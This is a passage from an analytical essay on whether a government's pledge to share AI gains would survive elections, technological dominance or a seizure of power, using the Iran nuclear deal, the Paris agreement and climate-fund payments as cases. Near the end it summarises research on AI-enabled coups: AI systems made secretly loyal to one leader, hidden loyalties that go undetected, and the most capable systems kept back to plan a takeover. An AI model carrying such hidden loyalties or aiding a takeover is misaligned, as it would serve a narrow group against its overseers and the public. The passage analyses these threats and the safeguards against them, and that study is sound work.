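The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was a political commitment. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted sanctions. Barack Obama's administration did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, and the State Department told Congress that nobody had signed it. Before the deal was complete, forty-seven Republican senators warned Iran that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

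Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. By then Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and dismantled thousands of centrifuges. A country that gave up its own AI programme in exchange for a share of a rival's profits would run a similar risk, because it would have to give up the programme before receiving the profits.

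Iran could not sue over the nuclear agreement, so it sued under the 1955 treaty that had helped American claimants after the revolution. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States not to obstruct trade in medicine, food and parts for aircraft safety. The same day the American government announced that it was ending the treaty, which required a year's notice.

The Paris climate agreement is a treaty under international law, but Barack Obama joined it in 2016 on his own authority. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. Under the exit clause, he could not give notice until November 2019, and leaving took another year. The United States was out for 107 days before Joe Biden brought it back in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later.

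Both withdrawals were lawful under the Paris agreement. A longer notice period would give a pledge's beneficiaries more time, but Senate approval might add little protection. The Senate had approved the 1992 climate convention underlying the Paris agreement, yet Trump ordered a withdrawal from that too in January 2026. Congress can try to stop a president from withdrawing unilaterally, as it did for NATO in a 2023 law that no president has yet tested.

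American payments to the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change, are a closer parallel to an AI sharing pledge. Obama promised $3 billion and paid $1 billion, and Trump stopped the payments. Biden paid another $1 billion and pledged $3 billion more. In 2025 Trump's administration cancelled the remaining $4 billion. Ordinary elections were therefore enough for the United States to abandon two thirds of what it had promised.

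These cases are good evidence that an American election can end a commitment, but they do not show how often this happens. Most treaties survive most elections, and in the alliance data, a change in a leader's supporters made no difference in democracies.

### A government that needs nothing from abroad

All these governments still needed other countries. A government that controls advanced AI may be less likely to honor its predecessor's sharing pledge, because it might no longer need foreign credit, fear other states or own much that foreign courts could seize.

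If AI systems did most of the work in its economy, such a government could collect enough revenue at home to do without foreign loans. It might design substitutes for many imports and build them with robots. Military superiority would make threats against it less credible. Its most valuable property would be models and data centres on its own territory, unlike the money Iran had left in American banks in 1979. If the United States broke a pledge, creditors could find little to seize abroad, because its property there is mainly embassies, bases and warships, which are immune from seizure.

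This argument concerns a situation that has never existed. The closest evidence comes from oil nationalizations during booms and from major powers that abandoned allies in war. It fits the argument, but the advantages involved were much smaller. Oil producers still had to sell their oil, and even the strongest powers in the alliance data had rivals.

### What rivals, allies and suppliers could still do

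Even a leading AI state would depend on others for a long time. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners agreed to coordinate the protection of AI supply chains through five working groups, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The agreement suggests that the United States cannot make everything it needs by itself.

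Competition also gives poorer countries some choice. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who gets AI's benefits. If one power broke its promises, countries could buy from the other. According to the Cairo Review, tighter American control of AI companies already makes Chinese open-source models more attractive. But in DigiChina's forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, one China specialist sees these open-source tools as a chance for Beijing to make other countries dependent on its technology. Another doubts that China would put its promises of equality above its political preferences.

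Whether this leverage is enough depends on whether it grows with the gains from AI. Suppose a government has promised 10 percent of its AI gains each year. If it stops paying, other countries can either end trade worth $1 trillion a year to it or cut its AI gains by 20 percent by withholding chips and machines.

| Yearly AI gains | Yearly cost of the pledge | Loss if others end trade | Loss if others withhold supplies |
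|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $5 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |

When gains are $5 trillion, the threat of losing either trade or supplies is enough to make a self-interested government pay. At $50 trillion, only the threat of losing supplies is enough, and that threat disappears once the state can make its own chips and machines. Suppliers would also have to act together, and data centres already built could run for years without them.

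The pessimistic argument depends on one government gaining a large lead and controlling everything it needs to keep it. The reply depends on several states staying close to the frontier, or on no state controlling the whole supply chain. In mid-2026 the reply was closer to the truth. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote for DigiChina that Chinese models were approaching the frontier. But the situation in mid-2026 is weak evidence of what would happen if AI began to improve itself quickly and a small lead became a large one.

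### Would a usurper keep the promise?

If a state had made a binding pledge, someone who later seized power there would legally inherit the obligation, as Costa Rica inherited Tinoco's obligations. In practice, new rulers often confirm old treaties because they want recognition and money. Egypt was receiving $1.3 billion a year in American military aid when its army took over from Hosni Mubarak in February 2011. Within two days, the army promised to respect all of Egypt's treaties, including its peace treaty with Israel.

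*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, explains why a future usurper might need less support. Past usurpers needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of these could refuse. AI systems that did the same jobs could be loyal to one leader from the start, or a company's staff could build in secret loyalties that nobody else detected. A small group might also keep the most powerful systems for itself and use them to plan the takeover.

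The paper is about how someone might take power, so any conclusions about earlier promises are inferred from it. A ruler who did not need the army's consent would probably not need American aid either, and so would lack the Egyptian officers' reason for keeping their treaties. Voters and courts could no longer force the ruler to pay. The safeguards the paper recommends, such as checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones, would therefore also protect a sharing pledge.

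A usurper might still keep a small promise, because the cost would hardly be noticeable. One percent of $50 trillion a year is $500 billion, more than twice what rich countries currently give in foreign aid. Someone so rich could give that much out of even a modest wish for foreign goodwill or a good reputation. But there is no evidence yet about how such a ruler would behave, and the same wealth would make complaints easy to ignore.
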